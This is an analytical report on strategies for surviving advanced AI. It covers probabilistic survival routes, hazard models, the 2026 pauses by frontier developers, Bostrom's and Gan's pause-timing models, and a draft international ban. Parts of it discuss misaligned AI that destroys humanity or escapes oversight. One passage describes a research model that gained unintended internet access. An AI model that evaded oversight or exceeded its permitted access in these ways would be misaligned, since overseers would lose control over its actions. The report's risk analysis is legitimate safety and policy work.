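# Sequential and combined routes for surviving advanced AI

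## The four routes and how their chances are multiplied

An existential risk from artificial intelligence is a risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a comparably lasting disaster. Most writing on the subject is about how the disaster would happen, whether through weapons, an engineered virus, or AI systems pursuing goals that nobody intended. A smaller body of work is about how humanity might survive. AI might stop improving before it becomes dangerous, or governments might ban dangerous AI. Engineers might build systems with harmless goals, or people might monitor harmful systems closely enough to stop them in time. Many serious plans combine two of these routes, such as pausing AI development to allow time for safety research. Combined plans are easiest to understand by comparison with the simple case, in which each route works alone.

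Three philosophers have drawn that picture in some detail. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises:

1. AI systems will keep improving until they become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

Together, the two premises imply that AI will destroy humanity, so anyone who expects humanity to survive must think that at least one of them is false and should explain how it fails. The authors like this framing because it puts a burden of proof on both sides. Stories about AI catastrophe sound speculative, but so do stories about how humanity avoids one when they are told in full.

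### Two ways for each premise to fail

Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories", which this report calls survival routes. In a **technical plateau**, scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful. In a **cultural plateau**, humanity bans research that would make AI extremely powerful. Either plateau makes the first premise false. With **alignment**, extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity. With **oversight**, extremely powerful AI exists and is misaligned, meaning that its goals would lead it to destroy humanity, but people reliably detect and disable these systems. Under alignment and oversight, the first premise is true but the second is false.

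For a technical plateau to protect humanity, it must rule out both AI that would destroy humanity unprompted and AI that a terrorist group could use to do so. Keeping machines from far exceeding human intelligence would not be enough, because millions of roughly human-level systems running much of the economy and many weapons could be a threat through their numbers. The paper gives two reasons to doubt a plateau. AI systems that help to build better AI systems could speed up progress, and performance has so far risen predictably with the computing power used in training. The paper also mentions sceptics' replies, such as that planning ability will not come from scale or that training data will run out. Even if correct, these replies concern the next few decades and give little reason to expect a plateau over the next few thousand years.

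A cultural plateau requires decision-makers to believe that the danger is real, judge it larger than the rewards of continuing to develop AI, and coordinate, since the rivals of any country or company that stops alone can carry on. It is unclear how much they would have to ban. Forbidding systems more advanced than today's might be enough, though that limit would be hard to define precisely. At the extreme, they might have to ban machine learning or even programming languages.

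Alignment here requires only that an AI have no goal that destroying humanity would serve. The AI does not have to be good, so one interested only in obscure mathematics would qualify. According to the paper, even this condition may be hard to meet, because AI systems and people will compete for energy and materials, and may compete over who controls whom. Laboratories also select for systems they can use. If a laboratory built AI systems so indifferent to humans that they left for outer space, it would have nothing to sell and would go back to working on useful ones.

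Finally, oversight can fail because a human supervisor misses something, a shutdown switch does not work, or a lie detector for AI gives a wrong reading. These risks matter more the longer oversight has to last.

### What counts as surviving, and for how long

The estimates depend on what "survive" means. Cappelen and colleagues count three outcomes as failures: extinction; near-extinction, in which the human population stays drastically reduced for thousands of years; and loss of autonomy, in which AI systems are so dominant that people can no longer make meaningful choices about their lives. They do not count loss of control, in which AI holds political power but leaves people considerable private freedom. Under their definition, a world with a mild machine government is therefore a success, while a world in which AI keeps humans in a sort of wildlife refuge is a doubtful case. In reply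 to a critic, they acknowledge that they also left out futures in which humanity lives on for ages at a very low level of welfare. P(doom) usually means the probability that AI destroys humanity, but in all the figures below it means the probability of any of the three failures. Readers who also count lasting misery as doom would put it somewhat higher.

By the same definition, AI is "extremely powerful" if it has the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival, even slowly. If fairly weak systems caused human extinction over several centuries, they would have been powerful enough to count, and the technical plateau would have failed.

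The authors judge survival over a few thousand years, although they think that their worries apply to shorter periods too. A ban therefore has to last for millennia, and no technology that people have given up after an accident has stayed given up for nearly that long. Oversight has to succeed against every dangerous system that anyone builds in that time. Someone who cared only about the next ten years could accept the same four definitions and give the routes very different odds.

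### Layers of cheese

The paper combines the routes using the Swiss cheese model of accidents. Each safety measure is a slice of cheese, the holes are the ways it can fail, and an accident happens only when a path runs through a hole in every slice. *What are the odds?* (Grossi 2025), a commentary on the paper, traces such models to James Reason's work in the 1990s and distinguishes this one from the usual kind. Grossi's example of the usual kind is protection against Covid. Border closures, limits on household movement and handwashing all operate at the same time, and whether the border is open doesn't affect whether people wash their hands. The four routes are sequential. Alignment matters only if both plateaus have failed, and oversight, as the paper defines it, matters only if alignment has failed as well.

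So the calculation takes the layers in order, and each one needs a conditional probability, which is the chance of one thing on the supposition that another has happened. Write T, C, A and O for technical plateau, cultural plateau, alignment and oversight, and read the upright bar as "supposing that". Then:

P(doom) = P(T fails) × P(C fails | T fails) × P(A fails | T and C fail) × P(O fails | T, C and A fail)

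Cappelen and colleagues compare this to tossing a series of biased coins. If the first coin lands heads, humanity survives. If it lands tails, humanity has to toss the second coin, and four tails in a row mean destruction. The oversight coin is tossed only in a world with extremely powerful, misaligned AI, so its odds are the odds of heads in that world. For the same reason, they regard it as a matter of wording whether two routes could hold at once.

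That supposition is easy to forget. Grossi gives the example that the best way to supervise powerful AI may be with other AI that people can trust. Much of the promise of oversight would then depend on alignment, and would disappear if alignment failed. Suppose someone gives each layer a 50% chance of success and thinks oversight is as likely as not to rely on aligned AI. Grossi argues that this person should cut the chance that oversight works, once alignment has failed, from 50% to 25%, which raises P(doom) from 6.25% to 9.375%. (Grossi describes this as an increase of roughly a third, but it is an increase of half.) The argument doesn't change the formula. It affects people who use their general estimate of oversight's chances as the last probability in the formula, but not those whose 50% already assumed a world without aligned AI.

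### Working through the estimates

The paper assigns chances of success to the four routes for several imaginary forecasters. The moderate optimist gives each route a 50% chance, supposing that the earlier ones have failed. The alignment fan gives alignment 50%, oversight 40%, a cultural plateau 20% and a technical plateau 10%. The pessimist gives each route 10%. A route's chance of failure is one minus its chance of success, and P(doom) is the product of the four chances of failure. In the table below, each cell shows the chance that the route fails, followed by the probability that humanity is still unprotected after it.

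| Layer | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 0.5 → 50% | 0.9 → 90% | 0.9 → 90% |
| Cultural plateau | 0.5 → 25% | 0.8 → 72% | 0.9 → 81% |
| Alignment | 0.5 → 12.5% | 0.5 → 36% | 0.9 → 72.9% |
| Oversight | 0.5 → 6.25% | 0.6 → 21.6% | 0.9 → 65.6% |
| **P(doom)** | **6.25%** | **21.6%** | **65.6%** |

Each drop between rows is the share of all futures in which humanity survives by the corresponding route. For the alignment fan, the shares are 10% for a technical plateau, 18% for a cultural plateau, 36% for alignment and 14.4% for oversight. The remaining 21.6% is doom. The moderate optimist gives all four layers the same chance of working, but technical plateau accounts for 50% of futures and oversight for only 6.25%. This difference comes entirely from the order, because oversight matters only if the first three layers fail, which happens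 in one future out of eight.

Multiplication also means that halving any one layer's chance of failure halves P(doom), if the other three chances stay the same. This is a big assumption, because a measure that strengthens one layer may well strengthen or weaken the next.

Two figures in the published text need correcting. The authors imagine a hesitant pessimist who puts each route's chance of success somewhere between 5% and 25%, and they report a P(doom) between roughly 24% and 81%. The upper end is right: 0.95 multiplied by itself four times over is 0.81. But the lower end should be 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 32%. (Five layers would give 24%, which may be how the figure arose.)

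The other error concerns how far apart the forecasters are. A strong optimist, who gives every route a 90% chance, arrives at a P(doom) of 0.01%. According to the paper, this optimist considers survival 6,561 times likelier than the pessimist does. That cannot be right, because the pessimist already gives survival a 34.4% chance. The optimist's figure is 99.99%, not quite three times as high. The factor of 6,561 is the ratio of the pessimist's P(doom), 65.61%, to the optimist's 0.01%. The caption to the estimates also multiplies the chances of success where it should multiply the chances of failure. Taken literally, it would swap the optimist's result with the pessimist's.

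The main point still holds, that people who differ by seemingly reasonable amounts on each route can differ enormously on P(doom). Cappelen and colleagues also argue that it is hard to get the figure below about 5%. Suppose the two plateaus together have an 80% chance of saving humanity. Extremely powerful AI then arrives in the remaining 20% of futures, and to keep P(doom) at or below 5%, alignment and oversight together must succeed in at least three quarters of those. Cappelen and colleagues regard this as a strong commitment. It is perhaps less strong than it sounds, since an even chance for alignment and an even chance for oversight if alignment fails already give 75%. The 80% for the plateaus is harder to defend, given how much they have said against them. In a commentary, the philosopher Leonard Dung raises a separate worry about the whole method, that if the list of routes is incomplete,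 the product is only an upper bound on the danger.

### Danger over time

Each of the four probabilities is a single figure for the whole few thousand years, which makes it hard to describe protection that lasts for a while and then fails. Modeling such protection requires a hazard, which is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet.

If the hazard is 0.1% a year, the chance of surviving one year is 0.999, and the chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999 to the power *t*. That is 99% for ten years, about 90% for a hundred, and 5% for three thousand. To have a 90% chance of lasting three thousand years, humanity would need to reduce the hazard to about one in 28,000 a year. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show the reason for the paper's deep pessimism about oversight. They also show why that pessimism depends on the paper's time horizon, since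 the same safety tools could work very well for a decade and still be almost useless over three thousand years.

Hazards come in two kinds. A **state hazard** is danger that builds up the longer we stay at a given level of AI capability. A **step hazard** is danger that comes from moving to a higher level. The distinction, usually called "state risk" and "step risk", seems to go back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), according to *State vs. step risk*, an entry on the effective altruism discussion site EA Forum. Asteroids are the standard example of a state risk, because the longer humanity waits without a defence, the more likely a big one is to hit. With a step risk, the total danger does not in general depend on how long the step takes.

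*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) illustrates both kinds of risk with a medical comparison. A patient with severe heart disease runs a small risk of dying every day, and these risks add up. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if it works the patient gains many years. Waiting might bring a better surgeon, but it also means more days with a bad heart.

The same trade-off appears when humanity holds AI at some level and later moves on. Suppose the state hazard is still 0.1% a year and the move to the next level carries a one-off 5% chance of catastrophe. If humanity waits twenty years before moving, its chance of surviving both the wait and the move is 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%. If it waits forty years and learns nothing, the chance falls to about 91%. But if research in the extra twenty years lowers the step hazard from 5% to 2%, the chance rises to about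 94%. The longer wait improves the odds as long as it gets the step hazard below roughly 3%.

The effect of delay therefore depends largely on which kind of hazard AI mostly presents. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk? (2022)* treats the creation of superintelligence as a step in which risk rises sharply when the first such system appears, then levels off, either because the catastrophe has happened or because the system can prevent all later ones. On that view, delay adds little risk from AI itself, though other dangers keep accumulating. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) stress instead that, for technology in general, faster progress shortens the time spent at each level. Where state hazards dominate, slowing down can increase the overall risk.

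The objections to oversight in Cappelen and colleagues' paper include both kinds of hazard. Fallible supervisors and switches let through a little danger every year for as long as misaligned systems exist, which is a state hazard. Cappelen and colleagues also expect new capabilities to outrun existing safety methods from time to time. That danger begins with a step and lasts until the methods catch up. Better switches would reduce the first hazard. Reducing the second depends more on waiting to take the next step until the safety work is ready, which seems closer to what a ban or a pause would do.

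Suppose governments ban the development of extremely powerful AI for forty years while researchers work out how to align it. The ban then ends, and aligned systems exist alongside humanity for the rest of the few thousand years. The research would have come too late without the ban, and humanity would not have survived the end of the ban if alignment had remained unsolved. The calculation has one row for a cultural plateau and another for alignment, so it is unclear where to count a future that needed both, one after the other.

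## A short pause by developers near the frontier

A forty-year ban is an ambitious version of this plan. In the most modest version, the companies with the most capable AI systems stop or slow their own work without any government action, spend between a few weeks and a few years on safety, and then carry on. This is a **temporary plateau**, a halt or slowdown in AI capability that ends before the period under study does. The added months are negligible over a few thousand years, so a pause can help humanity survive only as a **bridge**, a protection that needs to hold only until a more lasting one, usually alignment, is in place.

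A useful pause therefore raises the probability in the alignment row of the calculation and doesn't change the two plateau rows. If a pause raised the alignment fan's chance for alignment from 50% to 60% and changed nothing else, P(doom) would fall from 21.6% to 17.3%. Whether a pause of realistic length could do that much depends on how quickly people can use the time to make AI safer.

### The pauses of 2026

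Leading developers paused at least three times in the second half of 2026. In August, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* that OpenAI would pause some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. Reinforcement learning is a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

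The third pause was at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown in a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. In a sequel published on 30 November, he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data.

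Amodei gave two main reasons for the delay, in a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Anthropic wanted to better protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and to improve the model's alignment. No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the delay may last longer if the company is not satisfied with its progress by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees from the teams that advance its models to alignment and other safety work, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

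Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, and it is substantial compared with the company's lead. He pointed out that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. But the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous AI by a median of only two to three days, according to Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*.

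The estimate comes from the group's modeling, which assumes that pretraining stops for six weeks while the rest of Anthropic's research and development continues. Lifland thinks the result is slightly too low. The number is probably so small because researchers can keep looking for better methods during the six weeks, with help from the models they already have. The postponed training run then starts with better methods and makes up most of the lost time.

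Amodei's second essay also proposed a **waiting period** of 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much more capable model, during which the company would not use it to improve future models. Anthropic will try a 14-day version. Such a wait delays progress more than postponing a single training run, because it slows every round of improvement. If companies kept up a 14-day wait while AI was taking over AI research, Lifland expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. With a wait of 60 to 90 days, he expects delays of about two months and three and a half to five months, respectively.

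Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran a similar test with the AI Futures Project's latest model. They found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. During the wait, research would continue with the best AI model already in use, which would be only slightly behind the new one. They point out that these delays fall far short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei spoke of gaining in his first essay.

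A pause of a few months could still matter if little time is left. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that an AI system able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. On that forecast, a four-month delay, unlike a three-day one, would be a sizeable share of the time remaining.

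However, days of delay measure only a pause's effect on capability. If 100 people spend the six weeks on safety, they do more than eleven person-years of work. Even if dangerous AI arrives almost on schedule, that work could be valuable, but only if it makes the next models safer.

### Bostrom's trade-off

Bostrom accompanies his heart surgery comparison with a simple model of how long to wait before launching superintelligence. Safety research makes a later launch less likely to go wrong, but anyone who dies of ordinary causes before the launch misses the medical advances that might follow it.

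Bostrom assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left to live, which means a yearly death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5%. After a successful launch, the rate falls to 1 in 1,400, roughly that of healthy twenty-year-olds in rich countries today. If the only choice were between launching now and never launching, launching now would lengthen the average life whenever the chance of success multiplied by 1,400 years was more than 40 years, which is true for any risk of catastrophe below about 97%.

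A choice of date makes the problem more interesting. Let *m*₀ be the death rate before launch and *m*₁ the rate after a successful one. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happened today, and *r* the rate at which safety research reduces that risk. After *t* years the risk is *p*₀e^(−*rt*), and a person's expected remaining years of life are:

E(*t*) = (1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*)) / *m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*)) / *m*₁

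The part before the plus sign is the number of years the person can expect to live before the launch. The rest is the chance of being alive at the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times the 1,400 years that follow. Differentiating this and setting the result to zero gives the best launch date:

*t*\* = (1/*r*) × ln[ *p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁) ]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best date is today. The table below applies the formula to a starting risk of 50%.

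| Fall in risk per year | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay in the table is short when safety research is either very slow or very fast. If research cuts the risk by 2% a year, a year's wait lowers it from 50% to 49%, but each person has a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch. About half of those people would have died in a failed launch anyway, but the loss is still slightly larger than the gain. If research cuts the risk by 90% a year, waiting is very worthwhile at first, but after twenty months the remaining risk is too small to justify waiting longer. The best delay is longest at intermediate rates, where research reduces the risk fast enough to justify waiting but takes longer to remove most of it.

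Bostrom also considers giving less weight to years further in the future. This makes people willing to wait longer, since the centuries of extra life count for less. A 3% yearly discount raises the best delay in the 10% row from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after the launch is much better as well as longer, the best launch date moves earlier again. Over most of the range he considers, the best delay is at most a few years.

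### Why he would pause late

Bostrom then drops the model's assumptions that superintelligence is ready to launch and that safety research proceeds at a steady rate. He divides the wait into the time before artificial general intelligence (AGI) is technically ready to deploy and a deliberate pause after that point. AGI usually means AI that matches people at almost any intellectual task, though he does not define the term precisely.

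Before AGI exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess which of their methods will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the real system in confined settings, change it, and use it to speed up their work. Bostrom therefore expects very fast progress for weeks to months, then fairly fast progress for perhaps a year. Once the easy problems are solved, he expects progress to fall back to about its earlier rate for several years and then become very slow.

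On these assumptions, a month of waiting is worth most just after AGI arrives. The best pause then often lasts months or a few years. In some of his scenarios, even speeding up the work that leads to AGI is worthwhile, because the productive period of safety research begins sooner. He sums up the policy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

If nobody knows how dangerous the system is, it is also better to let test results determine the length of the pause than to fix it in advance. In another version of the model, researchers run a safety test each time their work has cut the risk by another 20%. A system with a 30% risk of catastrophe fails the test 30% of the time. These tests can help identify terrible systems, but they can't reliably tell a 10% risk from a 20% risk. Even so, people do better if they launch early after a run of passes and wait longer after failures. Anthropic's plan to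 review its progress in January follows the same logic, provided the company would really extend the delay after a bad result.

Bostrom's model assumes that AI can cause the catastrophe only when people launch it, so a finished system that researchers are still studying adds no such danger. He accepts that the world might become more dangerous around the time AGI arrives, for instance because weaker AI systems help people make biological weapons, and he finds that this shortens the best pause. But an unreleased system could also be dangerous if it escaped or someone stole it. OpenAI's September pause followed an incident with a research model. If the months after AGI arrives are dangerous, a late pause is riskier than his model implies.

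### Whose interests count

Bostrom's results depend heavily on counting only the interests of people now alive. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström finds this focus striking because Bostrom's earlier work did so much to draw attention to the huge number of people who might live in the future. He also objects that Bostrom's paper measures people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. Many people care what happens to humanity after they die. Häggström suspects that hardly anyone would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

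Häggström also objects that Bostrom doesn't discuss consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes so large a risk on everyone's behalf. He is especially alarmed that some versions of the model favor an immediate launch at a 95% risk of catastrophe. But in the simplest version, this happens only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year, so that waiting gains almost nothing.

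Bostrom states the restriction openly in his paper. He leaves the interests of future people to later work and warns that his results do not by themselves support any policy. In answer to similar criticism, he has said that he would not endorse the narrow view, all things considered. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, and he points out that governments already care much more about living citizens than about distant generations. Häggström calls the paper's warning a kind of deniability clause. Policymakers may well remember the advice to hurry but not the assumptions behind it.

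The restriction makes much difference to the answer if the question is whether humanity survives. Deaths from old age are terrible for those who die, but they don't threaten the species. Suppose that the danger of extinction from other causes is 0.1% a year while humanity waits, and that a successful launch removes it. To find the launch date that gives humanity the best chance of surviving, we can replace the 2.5% death rate in Bostrom's formula with 0.1% and set the rate after launch to zero. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best delay rises from about nine years to 38. If the risk falls by only 2% a year, the best delay rises from zero to about 117 years.

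In Bostrom's model, the main reason to hurry is that people keep dying of ordinary causes. People who accept his estimates of AI risk and safety progress but care mainly about humanity's survival should want a pause much longer than the ones he describes or than a company could manage alone.

### Gan's ceiling and deadline

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) leaves out ordinary mortality and asks what a regulator could promise. Gan defines catastrophe as an irreversible loss of human control over AI. This is broader than P(doom) as used so far, because even a mild machine government would count as a catastrophe.

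Gan imagines a laboratory whose computing power, or **compute**, doubles every six months. The scenario begins when AI can do all of software engineering and ends when AI can outperform top human experts at almost every intellectual task. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the laboratory uses 45% of its compute to serve customers, 50% for capability research and 5% for safety research.

Safety research adds to a stock of knowledge, *S*. The hazard at any moment is:

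hazard = (state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*)

State hazard rises with the capability of the current model, while step hazard also depends on how fast capability is growing. The stock of knowledge, *S*, reduces both in the same proportion, and each increase of about 0.69 in *S* halves them. What researchers learn from an early model continues to protect against later ones, so early work reduces risk for longer. Extra compute speeds up learning, but with sharply diminishing returns. Raising the share of compute used for safety from 5% to 100% makes learning only 2.74 times as fast.

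The regulator wants to stay within two limits. The **risk ceiling** limits the hazard in any month. Gan sets it at 0.049 a month for three leading companies together, or about 1.6% each. The **development deadline** requires each level of capability to arrive no more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. The deadline is there because rivals could catch up, which the AI Futures Project estimates would take the closest rival country about a year if the leader stopped.

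These promises may conflict. Without any safety knowledge, the final model's state hazard would be 57 times the ceiling. Researchers would have to halve it about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. With all the laboratory's compute devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17.2 months. The laboratory has 30 months (the original 18 plus the 12 that the deadline allows). However it schedules the work, it can therefore keep both promises only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes (17.2 divided by 30).

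Gan proposes a policy called **learn-then-replay**. For the first 12 months, the laboratory puts all its compute into safety and holds capability constant. By the end of the year it has four times as much compute as before, so the capability research that once took 50% of its compute now takes 12.5%. It then follows its original capability path exactly a year late and puts the other 87.5% into safety. Customers get nothing for 30 months, and over five years they lose 13% of the value they would have received.

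This policy meets both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as the scenario assumes. At the scenario's normal productivity, the policy would leave a 2% risk of catastrophe over the whole period, compared with 75% at full speed. At 0.69 times that productivity, the policy's risk would be 8%. A version with seven and a half months of learning and more compute for customers would leave a risk of 8% at normal productivity and reduce customers' loss to 4.1% of five years' value.

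The simulated risks are low because learn-then-replay keeps the hazard far below the ceiling most of the time. If the hazard stayed at the ceiling of 0.049 a month for all 30 months, the total risk would be about 77%, slightly higher than at full speed.

### Where the numbers come from

The 75% risk at full speed, the 18 months and the year of permitted delay all come from the AI Futures Project's judgments. Gan makes clear that none of these figures measures how well safety research works. Other estimates of the risk are much lower. Gan cites a forecasting group that gives a 25% chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and surveys of AI researchers with medians between 5% and 10%.

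The figure for the productivity of safety research is even less grounded in observation. The AI Futures Project judged that a system of independent safety reviews with a cap on risk would reduce the danger from 75% to about 40%. Gan treats that system as a 12-month pause and calculates that, for the pause to have that effect, a month of research at the usual level must remove 8.3% of all later danger. If the forecasters had said 60% instead of 40%, the same calculation would have given about 3.6% a month, less than half as much. At half the assumed productivity, with the ceiling and the other figures unchanged, no policy can keep both promises.

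The mathematics is still useful because it shows that a regulator who promises both a ceiling and a deadline is assuming safety research will be productive enough to meet them, whether or not anyone has tried to measure this. Otherwise, the scenario is best read as a worked example.

If the AI Futures Project is right that Anthropic's pause delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, then at Gan's assumed rate, ordinary safety research during the extra time would remove less than 1% of later danger. Nearly all of the pause's benefit would have to come from doing more safety work in the time available, for example by moving staff to it.

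Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. In Gan's basic scenario, a 12-month pause that moves capability researchers' compute to safety helps most at the start, when it cuts the risk from 75% to 15%. At full speed, three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months, and an early pause gives the laboratory time to prepare for them. After about month 16, waiting with the usual amount of safety research does more harm than good because the current model is already so dangerous.

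A later pause is better in Gan's model only under assumptions closer to Bostrom's. If safety research triples in productivity as models improve, and half of what researchers learned at the start no longer applies by the end, the best time to begin is just after month nine. Even then, the later pause leaves a risk of 27%, only slightly below the 30% for an immediate one. The disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous an advanced model is while people study it, and on how much of today's safety research will still apply to it. Neither is known precisely, but Gan's figures suggest that starting somewhat too early would add little risk.

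### When a pause helps

Whether a pause helps depends on how productive safety research is, and a pause with no useful safety work can be worse than no pause. Gan calculates what happens if safety research achieves nothing. In that case, limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute stretches the 18 months to 30 and raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with every dangerous model. Making researchers use AI models that are 21 months out of date raises the risk by 16.8 points, because it slows the last and most dangerous stretch the most.

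People who favor slowing down disagree about how quickly research could reduce the risk. Amodei believes that another year or two could reduce it greatly, and argues that current models have made safety research much more productive than it was a few years ago. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI systems helping. If Lifland is right, a company's pause could still improve the odds, but it would be far too short for researchers to solve alignment.

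The pause must also end before a less careful rival takes the lead. In the simplest case, which Bostrom calls a frontrunner "burning lead", the leading developer uses some of its advantage to take extra precautions while staying ahead. He finds this relatively attractive because it needs no new regulator and is unlikely to turn into a permanent ban. The pause ends when a competitor catches up, unless the evidence of danger is strong enough to persuade the competitor to stop as well. But a lead of a few months leaves little time for extra precautions. Rivalry also discourages companies from starting a pause. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies described intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

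In Gan's model, a laboratory that slows down just enough to stay under the risk ceiling uses up exactly its 12 months of lead, at the assumed productivity of safety research. It would need 25 months if safety research were half as productive, and 52 if it were a quarter as productive. The model treats the lead as fixed, so it cannot show how a rival would respond. A rival might speed up on seeing the leader stop, or might join the pause.

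The remaining danger is a jump in capability when the pause ends. While one kind of work stops, chips keep improving and researchers elsewhere keep finding better methods, building up unused potential called an **overhang**. Bostrom warns that this could lead to explosive progress after the pause, which would be riskier than steady progress, and that people would have missed the chance to get used to weaker systems first.

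In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk by 4.7 points even if safety research achieves nothing, because the laboratory comes back with more compute and spends less time at each dangerous level. This result assumes that a given gain in capability is equally dangerous at any speed. If a sudden gain is more dangerous than a gradual one, which seems plausible when people need time to test each new model, the faster progress after the pause could cancel the benefit or do net harm. Learn-then-replay avoids this problem because the laboratory returns to its original pace. But the laboratory could go much faster by then, so someone would have to hold it to that pace.

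Anthropic's six-week delay is a small example of catching up, since the AI Futures Project estimates that ordinary research makes up for all but two or three days of it. A company would have to restrict research as well as the training run to hold capability back for the full length of a pause. Holding it back for longer than the company's lead would require its rivals to stop too.

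## A long international ban that ends once alignment is solved

A single country could not delay advanced AI for long. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China both paused but did not stop other countries, the next country would probably catch up in a couple of years. They therefore propose a worldwide ban on superintelligence until developers can build it safely.

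An international ban is a cultural plateau while it holds. Its supporters intend it to last only until researchers solve alignment, so it does not have to hold for thousands of years. Before it ends, someone has to decide that alignment has been solved.

### The proposals

The shortest proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of technology, launched it in October 2025 with supporters including Prince Harry and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had 71,390 signatures. The signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is a "broad scientific consensus" that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports building it. They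 do not specify who would enforce the prohibition or judge whether the two conditions hold.

*A Narrow Path* (Miotti, davekasten and Tolga, 2024) divides its plan into three phases. In the first, countries pass laws and create institutions to prevent the development of AI that people cannot control. These measures should keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. In the second, international institutions protect the controls against rivalry between countries and rogue projects. The 20 years are a target for how long the controls should hold, not a test of whether it is safe to remove them. Such a test would presumably need what Miotti, in an interview, called a science of intelligence (Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*).

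Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, go furthest. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Bostrom notes that their treaty would have unlimited duration, although they seem to favor building superintelligence eventually. The book's website provides the details in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, by MIRI's technical governance team. A paper by Scher and colleagues, who belong to that team, contains the draft with a long commentary.

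### How the draft treaty would work

The draft limits how much computation anyone may use to train a model, an idea that goes back at least to *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023). Training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. Leading developers already exceed the upper limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows.

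To enforce the limit, governments would track down AI chips and move them into monitored facilities. Clusters outside these facilities could have at most the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. At full speed, 16 H100s would need two years to perform 10²⁴ operations.

However, this protection works only if algorithms don't improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling threefold each year. After four more years at that rate, the same small cluster could do in nine days what would take it two years today. The draft therefore also bans research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues dislike restricting research but see no alternative. They think enforcement is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for such work.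 Governments would check on these people through interviews, intelligence gathering and protection for whistleblowers.

Countries would first respond to violators with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, they could sabotage or bomb data centers, including those of countries that never signed. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that members would not have to join in, but the draft's first article requires them to "assist, or not impede" reasonable measures of this kind.

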